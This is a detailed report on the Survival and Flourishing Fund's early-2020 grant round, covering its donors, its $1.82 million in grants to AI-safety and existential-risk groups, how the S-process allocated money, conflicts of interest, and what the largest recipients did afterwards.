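# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant round of early 2020

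## Who paid for the round and who received the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes the evaluation of grant applications so that donors can decide where to give. In the first half of 2020 it ran a grant round, SFF-2020-H1, for the technology entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb and for a charitable account of its own. It recommended $1.82 million for 14 recipients, most of them working on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) or on the long-term future more broadly.

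### The fund and its donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself on its home page as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, has a changing group of independent assessors judge them, and gives the resulting recommendations to donors, who spend their own money. SFF is also a small donor itself, through a donor-advised fund (DAF) in its name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large Californian charity. A donor to a DAF gives money to a sponsoring charity, which then owns it and makes grants on the advice of the donor or someone the donor appoints. So when SFF's list names "SFF DAF" as the source of a grant, SFF advised on the grant and a sponsoring charity legally made it. That charity would usually have been the community foundation, though SFF notes that it occasionally uses other DAFs.

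The money in that account came originally from Tallinn. Before SFF existed, much of his giving to organizations went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US public charity that Andrew Critch founded in 2017 and that, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry, gives free services to university research groups working on existential risk. In August 2019 BERI announced that it would hand Tallinn's grantmaking over to other teams. Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* reproduced the notice, under which Critch would oversee the transfer and probably continue advising Tallinn. Within two weeks Milan Griffes, who was later one of the round's recipients, added that SFF had taken over some of the grantmaking. BERI gave SFF an initial grant of about $2 million, which SFF says came from Tallinn's donations to BERI.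 SFF also says that Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, established it with Tallinn's support.

Tallinn, born in 1972, is an Estonian programmer who helped build the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype. He co-founded two organizations concerned with existential risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, and both appear in the round. By the end of 2020 he had some reputation as a funder outside this circle. In the *Fortune* profile *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) judged that Tallinn had arguably done more than any other technology investor about the possible threat from AI, though he was much less famous for it than Elon Musk.

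McCaleb is an American programmer whose career also began in file sharing. *Jed McCaleb & Seemay Chou*, a profile on the website of the asteroid charity B612 Foundation, credits him with creating the eDonkey2000 network and the early Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, and with co-founding the payment company Ripple Labs and the Stellar Development Foundation, which maintains another payment network. He also founded the Astera Institute, which gives his aims as "accelerating progress, expanding potential, and increasing net happiness". These aims are broader than reducing existential risk. He had not funded SFF's previous round, and nothing in its records explains why he joined this one.

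### The call for applications

The call for applications went out on 28 January 2020. In *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March 7th*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, habryka (2020) wrote that SFF had taken over most of BERI's grantmaking and planned to give out between $0.8 million and $1.5 million. The username belongs to Oliver Habryka, who had helped judge applications for SFF in late 2019. LessWrong later received the largest sum in the round.

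Only charities could receive money. An individual, or a project without a legal entity, had to found a charity, belong to one, or find one willing to act as sponsor. The DAF is probably part of the reason, since US tax law penalizes grants from such accounts to individuals. habryka mentioned early plans for a separate round open to individuals and smaller projects, but said there was "nothing concrete yet". By the autumn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) was directing projects without an institutional home to a sister scheme, SFP, for smaller grants and service contracts.

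The round's recommendations exceeded the top of its planned range by $320,000, or 21%. McCaleb's share was $250,000, and without it the total would have been $1.57 million, only slightly over the plan. He may have joined after Habryka published the estimate, but this is a guess, because the call did not name the funders.

### The grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a single list of the grants it has recommended since 2019, with a row for each combination of funder and recipient. The 2020-H1 round has 28 rows. The table below combines them by recipient and shows amounts in thousands of dollars. The receiving charity is the organization that legally receives the money, sometimes for a project it hosts.

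| Recipient | Receiving charity | Tallinn | SFF's fund | McCaleb | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LessWrong | Center for Applied Rationality | 110 | 290 | 30 | 430 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | itself | 280 | 20 | 40 | 340 |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) | itself | 60 | 120 | 20 | 200 |
| 80,000 Hours | Centre for Effective Altruism USA | 30 | 120 | 30 | 180 |
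| The Future Society | itself | 130 | – | 30 | 160 |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | itself | 30 | 100 | 10 | 140 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs | 90 | – | 50 | 140 |
| Leverage Research | itself | 80 | – | – | 80 |
| AI Impacts | MIRI | 40 | – | 20 | 60 |
| Milan Griffes | Johns Hopkins University | 30 | – | – | 30 |
| BERI/CSER Collaboration | BERI | 20 | – | – | 20 |
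| Metamorphic Group | Children, Families, and Communities | 10 | – | 10 | 20 |
| Convergence Analysis | itself | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| Future of Humanity Foundation | itself | – | – | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **920** | **650** | **250** | **1,820** |

LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and, increasingly, about AI. MIRI does mathematical research on making very capable AI systems safe. It hosted AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop. QURI builds tools for forecasting and estimating uncertain quantities. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. The Future Society works on AI governance. FLI and GCRI deal with large-scale risks from technology and other causes.

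The smaller recipients were more varied and included a company, Metamorphic Group. Leverage Research was a research group interested in psychology and the early stages of sciences. Griffes's grant was for a master's degree in mental health. The BERI/CSER Collaboration was BERI's assistance to the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded. Convergence Analysis studied strategy for reducing existential risk, and the Future of Humanity Foundation raised money for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

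Half of the 14 grantees received their money, $880,000 or 48% of the total, through another body. The charities-only rule was therefore less restrictive than it might seem. A website, a company and a student were all funded, the student because a university could take the money on his behalf. The rule also means that the legal recipients differ somewhat from the intended ones. For example, MIRI was due to receive $400,000, of which $60,000 was for AI Impacts.

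All 28 rows give the purpose as general support, meaning that the recipient could spend the money on any of its work. This gave large organizations almost complete freedom in how to use a grant. Hosted projects had less, because the list specifies support of the project and not of its host, and Griffes's grant was only for the cost of one degree.

### How concentrated the money was

All the sums here come from adding up the rows of SFF's list. Tallinn's own grants made up 51% of the round, grants from SFF's fund 36%, and McCaleb's grants 14% (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). About 86% of the money came either directly from Tallinn or from a fund started with his donations.

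SFF's published history traces about 62% of the round to Tallinn, counting his own $920,000 and perhaps $200,000 from his first gift to SFF's fund. The fund started with about $2 million, and SFF's list assigns $880,000 of its money to grants in the third quarter of 2019 and $920,000 in the fourth. If those grants all went ahead, only about $200,000 of the original money was left for 2020, when SFF recommended $650,000 in grants from the fund. At least $450,000 or so must have come in later, and SFF does not identify the donor. It could well have been Tallinn again, which would bring his share of the round to about 86%.

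LessWrong and MIRI together took 42% of the money, and the top seven recipients took 87%. The other seven shared $230,000, little more than half of what LessWrong was to get. The average grant from all funders combined was $130,000, close to what FLI and GCRI each got, but five recipients got $30,000 or less.

The three funders distributed their money differently. Tallinn supported 13 of the 14 recipients, all except the Future of Humanity Foundation, and gave 30% of his money to MIRI. SFF's fund supported only five and gave 45% of its money to LessWrong. McCaleb divided a much smaller sum among ten, with GCRI getting the most at $50,000. Some organizations received much more from one funder than from another. MIRI got $280,000 from Tallinn and $20,000 from SFF's fund, while FLI, which Tallinn had helped to found, got more than three times as much from SFF's fund as from Tallinn. These differences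 arose in the S-process, SFF's method for turning the judgments of several evaluators and funders into grant amounts, and do not necessarily mean that the funders disagreed about the recipients' merits.

The five recipients with money from all three sources (LessWrong, MIRI, QURI, 80,000 Hours and FLI) account for 71% of the total. Five others had only one funder, and of those only Leverage Research was to get more than $30,000.

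The share of this money that went to AI safety depends on which recipients are counted. The three whose main subject was AI (MIRI, The Future Society and AI Impacts) received $560,000, or 31%. Including LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and FLI, which each had AI as one of several major concerns, raises the share to 72%. Every grant was for general support, so the list does not show where between those figures the true share lies. GCRI and the Cambridge centre also did some work on AI.

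The round mostly continued earlier support. Six recipients, with 61% of the money, already appear in SFF's records for 2019: LessWrong, 80,000 Hours, The Future Society, FLI, GCRI and AI Impacts. The Cambridge centre also received grants that year, though not through BERI. MIRI and QURI were the new recipients of large grants.

Although MIRI was new to SFF's records, Critch had been a research fellow there. He had also co-founded BERI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which received LessWrong's money. Grants to the two organizations Tallinn co-founded total $160,000, counting the BERI/CSER Collaboration as one of them. Such ties were hard to avoid in a field this small and are not by themselves evidence of favourable treatment, but they make it important to know who judged the applications.

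### Recommendations and payments

SFF's list shows grants it "recommended" and has no column for the date or confirmation of a payment, so the amounts should be read as recommendations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), which covers the second round of that year, warned that some listed grants might not happen if the funders found them too difficult or slow to finalize, and that others might appear later. SFF had attached the same warning to the round before this one.

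The long list also has at least one large gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) includes 15 grants from Tallinn, worth $1.09 million. The long list omits all of them and includes only the grants from SFF's own fund for that round. It does include grants from Tallinn and McCaleb for 2020-H1, but a missing row or two would be hard to detect.

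Tallinn reported $4.3 million of "endpoint grants" for the year (grants to the organizations that use the money, rather than to intermediaries) in *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*, and wrote that most of it had gone through SFF's rounds. The grants listed under his name in the two rounds of 2020 total $3.6 million, or 84% of that figure. This suggests that most of his recommended grants were made, although it cannot confirm any particular one.

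### The size of the round

This round was very small by SFF's later standards and slightly smaller than the previous one, for which the 2019-Q4 announcement lists about $2.0 million. The same kind of addition gives about $3.6 million for the second round of 2020, against a planned $2.5 million to $3 million. SFF's fund and McCaleb contributed the same amounts as in the first half, $650,000 and $250,000, so the whole increase came from Tallinn, whose contribution nearly tripled to $2.7 million. For the main round of 2026, SFF expected the total to reach $63.64 million, 35 times the amount in early 2020 and more than double the top of its earlier estimate. By then Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was giving alongside Tallinn.

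Tallinn's own giving had grown at a similar pace. In 2020 he began a five-year pledge. According to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, his minimum for the last year, 2024, was $42 million, or 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. He gave $51 million in endpoint grants that year. The $920,000 he gave in the first round of 2020 was less than 2% of that $51 million.

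## How the S-process turned judgments into amounts

The S-process, short for "simulation process", combines two sets of judgments. Recommenders, the people brought in to evaluate applications, state how valuable money would be to each applicant. The funders state how much they want to rely on each recommender. A spreadsheet converts these numbers into grant amounts, and the funders can try different degrees of reliance before they commit any money.

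### The recommenders

The names and number of the recommenders in early 2020 are not established. A machine-written abstract of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* names the three funders but not the recommenders who advised them.

The rounds before and after this one had six recommenders each. For the last quarter of 2019, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) named the five who agreed to be named: Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad and Oliver Habryka. For the second half of 2020, it named only Habryka and Rogstad. SFF changes its panel regularly, so their presence in both rounds doesn't establish that they also served in the one between.

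The best account of a recommender's work comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who served in the second round of 2021 and again in 2024. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, he recalled that Tallinn chose the candidates in 2021, then picked the panel from them using a few rules of thumb and some randomness. Tallinn wanted a variety of views and a mix of new and returning people.

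### From curves to grants

The abstract confirms that the round used a spreadsheet of marginal utility functions, that its numbers were estimates of how valuable each grant would be, and that the funders made final adjustments. SFF's announcements for the neighbouring rounds describe the same procedure in almost identical words, so the rest of the official account very probably holds for this round too. The announcements leave out the arithmetic, and the best evidence for it is what participants remember of other rounds.

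A recommender first gives each application a marginal value function, a curve showing what the next dollar is worth once the applicant has received a given sum. Zvi recalls in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that three numbers determined the curve in 2021: the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and the curvature in between. The recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their curves. The funders set similar curves for the recommenders, so a funder can become less willing to defer to a recommender as that person directs more money. The official text for late 2020 describes both the revisions and the funders' curves.

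The spreadsheet then allocates the money in small steps. Each sum goes from the funder to the recommender the funder currently values most, and on to the application that recommender currently values most. After each step, the spreadsheet updates all the values. This description comes from participants' recollections, which differ slightly. In Zvi's version, the recommenders take turns allocating $1,000 each until they have used up the budgets the funders gave them. Every amount on the early 2020 list is a multiple of $10,000, whereas the next round's amounts are given to the nearest $1,000, so the steps may have been larger in early 2020, or someone may have rounded the results.

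Suppose a funder has $50,000 to give in steps of $10,000 and relies on two recommenders, A and B, to judge three charities, X, Y and Z. A values the first dollar to X, Y and Z at 10, 6 and 0, and B values it at 0, 6 and 10. These values fall in a straight line as a charity receives more money, reaching zero at $100,000 for X and Y and at $50,000 for Z. The funder values the first dollar allocated by A at 10 and the first allocated by B at 8.5, and both values fall in a straight line to zero at $100,000.

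| Step | Funder's value for A | Funder's value for B | Who allocates | Charity (value of the next dollar) |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.5 | A | X (10) |
| 2 | 9 | 8.5 | A | X (9) |
| 3 | 8 | 8.5 | B | Z (10) |
| 4 | 8 | 7.65 | A | X (8) |
| 5 | 7 | 7.65 | B | Z (8) |

X gets $30,000, Z gets $20,000 and Y gets nothing, although Y has the highest average score for its first dollar (6, against 5 for each of the others). Y was neither recommender's first choice, and the money ran out before either one's ranking reached it. With a larger budget, Y would tie with Z in B's ranking at the seventh step. If the funder instead followed the average of the two recommenders' curves, Y would get $30,000 and X and Z would get $10,000 each.

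So one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a project funded, provided that the funder trusts that person with enough money. SFF intends this, and warns in its announcements that the process favours things "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. An unusual project can get money without persuading a whole committee. The drawback is that the calculation gives no weight to opposition. A's score of 0 for Z could mean that Z is useless or dangerous, and Z gets its $20,000 either way.

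The scores also mean little outside one recommender's own list. Multiplying all of A's scores by 100 would not change the grants in the example, because the funder's curves determine whose turn it is. Zvi thought that honest estimates of impact should differ between charities by factors of ten or more, but nobody on his panel entered numbers that far apart. He saw the scores as mostly a rank order.

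### Vetoes and the funders' discretion

In both neighbouring rounds, any recommender who objected to a grant had one formal remedy, which was to veto the group's public endorsement of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) still includes this rule. A veto kept the grant off the published list but did not stop the funder from making it.

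If the rule applied in early 2020, as seems very likely, the round may have led to grants that are missing from its list. SFF promised that all grants from its own fund would eventually appear on its website, with or without the group's endorsement, but it made no such promise for grants from Tallinn or McCaleb. A vetoed grant from either of them could have remained unpublished, along with the recommender's objection.

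The veto also put recommenders in an awkward position, because anyone who did not block an endorsement appeared to approve of the grant. For this reason, Zvi's panel unanimously gave up the veto in the second round of 2021. Zvi wrote that he would otherwise have used it against the AI Objectives Institute, which was to get $485,000 and whose work he considered harmful on balance. By the next round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) was printing an asterisk beside a grant for each recommender who wanted to disown it publicly. The $100,000 grant to the Earth Law Center has one. This is better for outsiders, who can now see both the grant and the objection.

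The funders had much more freedom than the recommenders. They could adjust the final amounts, talk to recommenders outside the process and make grants that were not among its recommendations. They could also change the total they gave. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka told Austin Chen that a funder moves last and can see which grants another million dollars would produce before deciding whether to give it. A funder who finds the recommenders' reasoning poor can reduce the sum or withdraw. Habryka was describing the general design in 2026, but that design would explain how a round could end up well above its planned total.

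### Why the funders' lists differed

SFF's fund was to give far more to LessWrong than to MIRI, while Tallinn was to give far more to MIRI. The process can produce such a difference in several ways.

One reason the funders' money could go to different charities is that they trusted different recommenders. Suppose two funders have $20,000 each, and one relies only on recommender A and the other only on recommender B. The first funder's money all goes to charity X and the second's all goes to charity Z, even if neither funder has an opinion about either charity.

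The order of allocation could also matter. If one funder has already given X $40,000, recommender A values the next dollar to X and to Y equally, so a second funder relying on A would divide its money between them. The two funders' lists would then differ even though they were based on the same judgments. It is unknown whether the spreadsheet took account of one funder's grants when it allocated another's in early 2020.

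The funders may also have had different aims. For the following round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund referred applicants to Tallinn's statement of priorities and gave a separate, much more general one for its own fund. Finally, the funders could have changed the amounts by hand at the end, perhaps to avoid making many small payments to the same charity. SFF's fund had only five recipients, which would fit this explanation.

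We can't tell from the table of grants which of these explanations is right, and the neighbouring rounds help only a little. In both of those rounds, SFF's fund also gave more than Tallinn did to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), LessWrong's host: $150,000 against $50,000 in late 2019, and $212,000 against $19,000 in late 2020. In late 2020 Tallinn gave MIRI $543,000, and the fund gave it nothing. This looks like a lasting difference in trust or priorities, although a fixed order of allocation might have the same effect. FLI does not fit the pattern, since the fund gave it more than Tallinn did in early 2020, but later that year Tallinn gave it 15 times as much as the fund.

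### What the process rewarded

Zvi's main criticism was that the process rewarded applicants for asking for a lot of money, having a familiar story about their impact, and being known to the right people.

The S-process rewards large requests because of the shape of the curves. If the curve is a straight line, a charity receives money until the value of its next dollar falls to a cut-off, the level at which the budget runs out. If the first dollar is worth *v*, the charity could use at most *T* dollars, and the cut-off is *c*, then the grant is *T* × (1 − *c*/*v*). With a first dollar worth 10 and a cut-off of 6, a charity that could use $50,000 gets $20,000, and one that could use $100,000 gets $40,000. An applicant who convinces a recommender that it could use twice as much therefore gets twice as much, even if its work is no better.

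A recommender could counteract this by bending the curve, but Zvi considered extreme curvature a hack and found that the available adjustments did not fully correct the problem. He regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group, and blamed the default curves and the institute's modest request. SFF's list does not show how much applicants requested, so it is impossible to tell how much this affected the grants of early 2020.

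By 2024 SFF had improved the curves so that recommenders could build them from several straight pieces and show, for example, that a charity's first $100,000 was urgent and the rest nearly worthless. That year Zvi saw that many applicants were now requesting far more than they had ever spent, much as his own published advice had suggested, and he went through the applications separately to mark down the unreasonable ones. He guessed that asking for more still helped slightly on average, though it backfired with at least one recommender.

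Recommenders had little time, so they relied on existing impressions, people they trusted and kinds of work they already recognized as useful. In 2021 Zvi's panel allocated $9.6 million after a handful of long meetings and whatever reading its members could fit in. He thought several six- and seven-figure grants had received remarkably little investigation. Insiders were also more likely to know that they should apply.

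Some of this criticism may not apply to early 2020. Zvi argued that his round had too much money for the number of good applications, and that any recommender in sole charge of the money would have returned a substantial part of it. To get funded, an applicant mostly had to be better than nothing. The early 2020 round had less than a fifth as much money, so its recommenders may have had to be choosier. But a smaller budget doesn't give recommenders more time to investigate, and the large share that went to earlier grantees is consistent with recommenders relying on reputation.

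Zvi thought that his fellow recommenders were honest and cooperative, and that outsiders should apply because applying took so little effort compared with what they might gain. Recommenders could also look for applicants themselves. Zvi brought in Emergent Ventures India, a programme of grants to individuals, which was to get $115,000.

SFF later added "speculation grants", quick grants that a separate group can make before the main round. By 2024 an application needed at least $10,000 in speculation grants to be sure of consideration. Zvi found that this greatly raised the quality of the applications, but it also meant an unknown applicant first had to convince another set of well-connected people. He was emphatic that lack of time still favoured insiders.

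*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) also introduced a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves, to help charities like Y in the example. This recommender directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended that year, so most of the money still depended on individual recommenders' enthusiasm.

Recommenders have their own incentive problem. If A and B both like the same charity, A can give it a low score, let B pay for it, and save money for another favourite. Zvi felt this temptation but believed his panel resisted it. Habryka sees it as one reason to have the funder move last, since the funder can read the recommenders' notes and withhold money from anyone who seems to be doing this. How well this check works depends on how attentive the funder is.

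### Conflicts of interest

Habryka says he built the S-process. He also runs LessWrong, which got the largest sum in early 2020, but it is not known whether he was a recommender in that round. He was a recommender in the first round of 2021, when LessWrong was to receive $1,055,000, but the announcement from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not say whether he took part in that decision. According to SFF, Critch co-developed the S-process. He was a recommender in late 2019, when CFAR, which he had co-founded, was to receive $200,000.

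The neighbouring rounds' announcements mention no rule about recusal, but one existed by late 2021. Recommenders declared their conflicts, and the panel voted on whether each was serious enough to require recusal. A recused recommender could answer questions about the organization but could not fund it or join the discussion. Zvi, who wrote often for LessWrong and had a close friend on its team, was recused from judging Lightcone Infrastructure, which ran the site. He agreed with the decision but thought it had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

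Recusal is a fairly weak safeguard in this process, because any other recommender can still favor funding the charity, and the recused recommender still scores the other charities competing for the same money. If SFF had the rule in early 2020, it would have stopped Habryka from funding LessWrong himself, but not from influencing how much money was left for it.

Tallinn's ties to FLI and the Cambridge centre raise a different issue because he was spending his own money and could favour any organization he liked. He gave FLI and the centre little in this round. Most of FLI's money came from SFF's fund, so it would matter who acted as the funder for that money. In its announcements for the neighbouring rounds, SFF treats the fund as a funder like the others but doesn't say who set its curves. If Critch did, his past roles at CFAR and MIRI would be relevant even if he was not a recommender.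 The fund's largest grant, for LessWrong, went through CFAR, though the fund gave MIRI little and BERI nothing.

Overlapping roles became more common as the sums grew. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants for reducing long-term risks. Its *May 2021* (2021) grant report lists Habryka among the fund's managers and mentions that the fund had applied to SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million. In its two rounds of 2021, SFF recommended $675,000 and $1,417,000 for the fund, and Habryka was a recommender in both rounds.

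### Grants without published reasons

SFF's list gives the purpose of each grant but no reasons for it. By contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report has a signed explanation for each of its 12 grants. Two of those grants, of $100,000 each, went to organizations that SFF also supported that spring.

Matt Wage explained the grant to 80,000 Hours by saying that it had a strong record of drawing people into effective altruism, had missed its fundraising target and seemed to be running out of likely funders. Helen Toner's explanation for MIRI first acknowledged that much of its research was secret, and that the rest did not fit into an existing discipline and depended on guesses about how AI would develop. She supported the grant because of the team's record, some good recent hires and a decision theory paper that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted. Readers can disagree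 with this reasoning, or check a few years later whether MIRI produced more work of that kind, but they can't assess the $340,000 that SFF recommended for MIRI in the same way.

Habryka wrote four of the explanations and apologized that they were shorter than usual, partly because of the pandemic. He said he recommended one $40,000 grant mostly based on references and a few conversations, so readers could give that recommendation less weight.

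The two funds also answered to different people. The Long-Term Future Fund sought money from both small and large donors, who had to judge it by what it published. SFF's funders could see the recommenders' numbers directly. A panel whose members disagree may also have no shared rationale to publish, especially when a grant depends on one person's enthusiasm. Individual recommenders could still have explained their own reasoning. SFF's rules for both neighbouring rounds let recommenders publish their own inputs, as long as they protected applicants' privacy and the anonymity of any colleagues who wanted it.

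## What the seven largest recipients went on to do

The seven largest recipients' work since 2020 includes a bestselling book and a famous open letter, but it is hard to credit any of it to this round. Every grant was for general support, so the money was pooled with the recipient's other funds, and most recipients had other donors. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page, for instance, lists Tallinn as one of several donors who have each given MIRI at least $500,000. The recipients' later work shows what sort of organizations SFF backed, but not what they would have been unable to do without its grants.

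Recipients' budgets give a little evidence of how much each grant mattered, since a grant that pays for half a year's work probably matters more than one that pays for two weeks. MIRI (2025) put its 2020 spending, its highest until then, at $7.7 million. Its $340,000 from this round was about 4% of that, or enough for 16 days. Lightcone Infrastructure, which now runs LessWrong, puts average annual budgets from 2020 to early 2023 at roughly $6 million for 80,000 Hours and $2.3 million for itself. On those figures, the grant to 80,000 Hours was 3% of a year's budget and the one to LessWrong was 19%, though LessWrong's share was probably higher in 2020, before the team expanded. GCRI spent about $300,000 in 2020, so its $140,000 grant was nearly half of its spending.

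### Later grants from SFF

Another possible measure is whether SFF's donors funded the recipients again. This table totals the later awards on SFF's list, in thousands of dollars. It includes grants from the Initiative Committee (SFF's other channel for recommending grants) and sums that appear to depend on matching donations from other people.

| Recipient | Early 2020 | All later awards | Latest round with an award |
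|---|---:|---:|---|
| LessWrong, later Lightcone Infrastructure | 430 | 12,505 | 3,682 (2026) |
| MIRI | 340 | 2,204 | 1,607 (2025) |
| QURI | 200 | 523 | 62 (2024) |
| 80,000 Hours | 180 | 212 | 200 (2024) |
| The Future Society | 160 | 1,399 | 469 (2026) |
| FLI | 140 | 370 | 370 (late 2020) |
| GCRI | 140 | 325 | 53 (2024) |

All seven received more money later, but this is weak evidence that they achieved much. About three quarters of the $17.5 million came from Tallinn, who had already judged these organizations worth supporting, and the recommenders often came from the same circle. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares, its president, among the six recommenders on that year's main track. MIRI's $1.6 million came from that round. SFF's recusal rule should have kept them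 from judging their own employer, but the other recommenders knew whom they worked for.

Gaps in the funding are also hard to interpret. MIRI received nothing for its own work from 2021 to 2023, when it had large reserves and wasn't running fundraisers. FLI isn't listed as a recipient after 2020, but it appears as a funder in 2023.

### LessWrong

In 2020 LessWrong was a small team inside its host, CFAR. The team had revived a forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and ran the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research. The team appears in SFF's list as LessWrong in the first half of 2021, when it was awarded $1,055,000, and as Lightcone Infrastructure in the second half. CFAR received the money on its behalf until 2024, when Lightcone had its own charity.

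The new name covered a much larger set of projects. Lightcone bought and renovated Lighthaven, a 30,000-square-foot campus in Berkeley that it rents out for conferences and research programmes. It also designed the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 and that has had more than nine million views. LessWrong had 4.2 million users in 2025, almost twice as many as in earlier years, and its moderators had to sift through a large number of machine-written submissions.

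Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, estimates that his team deserves about 30% of the credit for *AI 2027*, because its design helped the scenario spread and few other teams could have done the design as well. This figure is a guess by an interested party in a fundraising appeal. It also measures only reach, and Habryka says it is not obvious that reaching people did good. He thinks *AI 2027* probably helped, although he considers its timelines too short.

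In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked about 200 people doing promising work on catastrophic risks what had influenced their careers or made them more effective. It weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be and compared them with what each influence had cost. LessWrong cost about $46 per point of impact, 80,000 Hours $88 and CFAR $273. Only SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme, cost less than LessWrong, at $9. The influences mostly predate SFF's grant, so the survey supports the recommenders' choice of LessWrong but provides little evidence about what the grant achieved.

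Eli Rose, who worked on these surveys, warned against reading too much into them. Open Philanthropy invited people who were already doing work it admired, so the surveys probably missed people whom LessWrong had put off or led astray. A forum that its users write for free can also be very valuable without being able to make good use of more money. Rose guessed that the value of extra money fell three to ten times as steeply for LessWrong as for many other grantees, though he called this "a very made-up number".

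Lightcone came close to running out of money. It had taken grants from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022, and later settled with FTX's estate. Tallinn and an affiliate of SFF provided $1.7 million towards the settlement as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone until the withheld half totals $1.29 million, so the recent sums in the table overstate what Lightcone receives.

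In December 2025 Habryka wrote that Lightcone Infrastructure needed about $2 million for the next year and would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page showed $1,457,155 by June. SFF's 2026 round then brought Lightcone a recommendation of $3 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation, Good Ventures, had earlier stopped making grants in this area.

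Lightcone's appeal also quotes its critics. Mikhail Samin advised against donating, partly because running LessWrong costs much less than Lightcone spends, and partly because he thinks Habryka puts personal conflicts ahead of shared goals. Another commenter asked whether the staff, who were earning about $230,000 each, should halve their salaries. Habryka says he would find the forum a good home if Lightcone closed, but would not want to run it for long on a much smaller budget. He estimates that advertising would bring in about $40,000 a year, against costs of more than $1 million.

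Samin's point about cost matters for judging the 2020 grant because SFF was then supporting a website, while Lightcone now also runs a conference venue and a design studio. Someone who thinks the forum was a bargain in 2020 could reasonably doubt that the whole organization is one today.

### MIRI

Most of MIRI's research in 2020 was secret, but some of its staff published. Scott Garrabrant developed *Cartesian Frames*, a mathematical framework for describing which parts of a situation can be seen as an agent making choices, and Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. MIRI also spent some of its budget on places outside Berkeley where researchers could live and work together during the pandemic.

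In December 2020, within a year of SFF's grant, MIRI announced that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 was making too little progress and that it would change direction. Some of its staff left. Outsiders couldn't read most of that research, so MIRI's own assessment is the best evidence about it.

The recommenders did not necessarily make a mistake. They were betting on a difficult research programme, and such bets often fail. Even published work is hard to assess. Alex Flint, who had judged applications as a recommender in SFF's previous round in late 2019, asked in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* which AI safety research from 2012 or 2018 had really advanced the field. He found the question "fearsomely difficult" even years later.

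MIRI dates the end of its mainly technical period to about 2022. MIRI (2024) described a new strategy with several new teams, and by 2025 the organization's main aim was to persuade governments and the public to stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It still supports a little technical research. The 2020 donors therefore helped sustain an organization that now does quite different work, which was always possible with an unrestricted grant. It is unclear whether they would have chosen to fund the present work, although Tallinn, at least, has continued to give.

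The centre of the new strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that came out in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. By MIRI's account, reviews were polarized, with some journalists calling the book essential and others dismissing it. MIRI also said that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned, but that the purpose was to raise an alarm, not to make money.

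Lightcone built the book's website and worked on its marketing, for which Habryka claims about 7% of the credit. Two of the round's recipients therefore contributed to the same book, so anyone adding up the achievements of SFF's grantees should count it only once.

MIRI also has a governance team, which has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence and took part in the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. MIRI says that members of Congress have told it the book affected their thinking. It said this while asking for donations, and acknowledged that it was too early to judge the book's effects and that better conversations with politicians had not yet led to much action.

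The fundraiser, MIRI's first since 2019, tested how many donors would support the new direction. It aimed for $6 million. MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that it received $1.8 million from about 350 donors, more than half of them new, and $1.6 million in matching money from SFF. The total was 57% of the target, but it made this the most successful fundraiser in MIRI's history. The SFF money depended on other people giving the same amount, and $1.3 million of donations arrived in the last week of the year. The match may have encouraged some of them, but people often give to charity at the end of December anyway.

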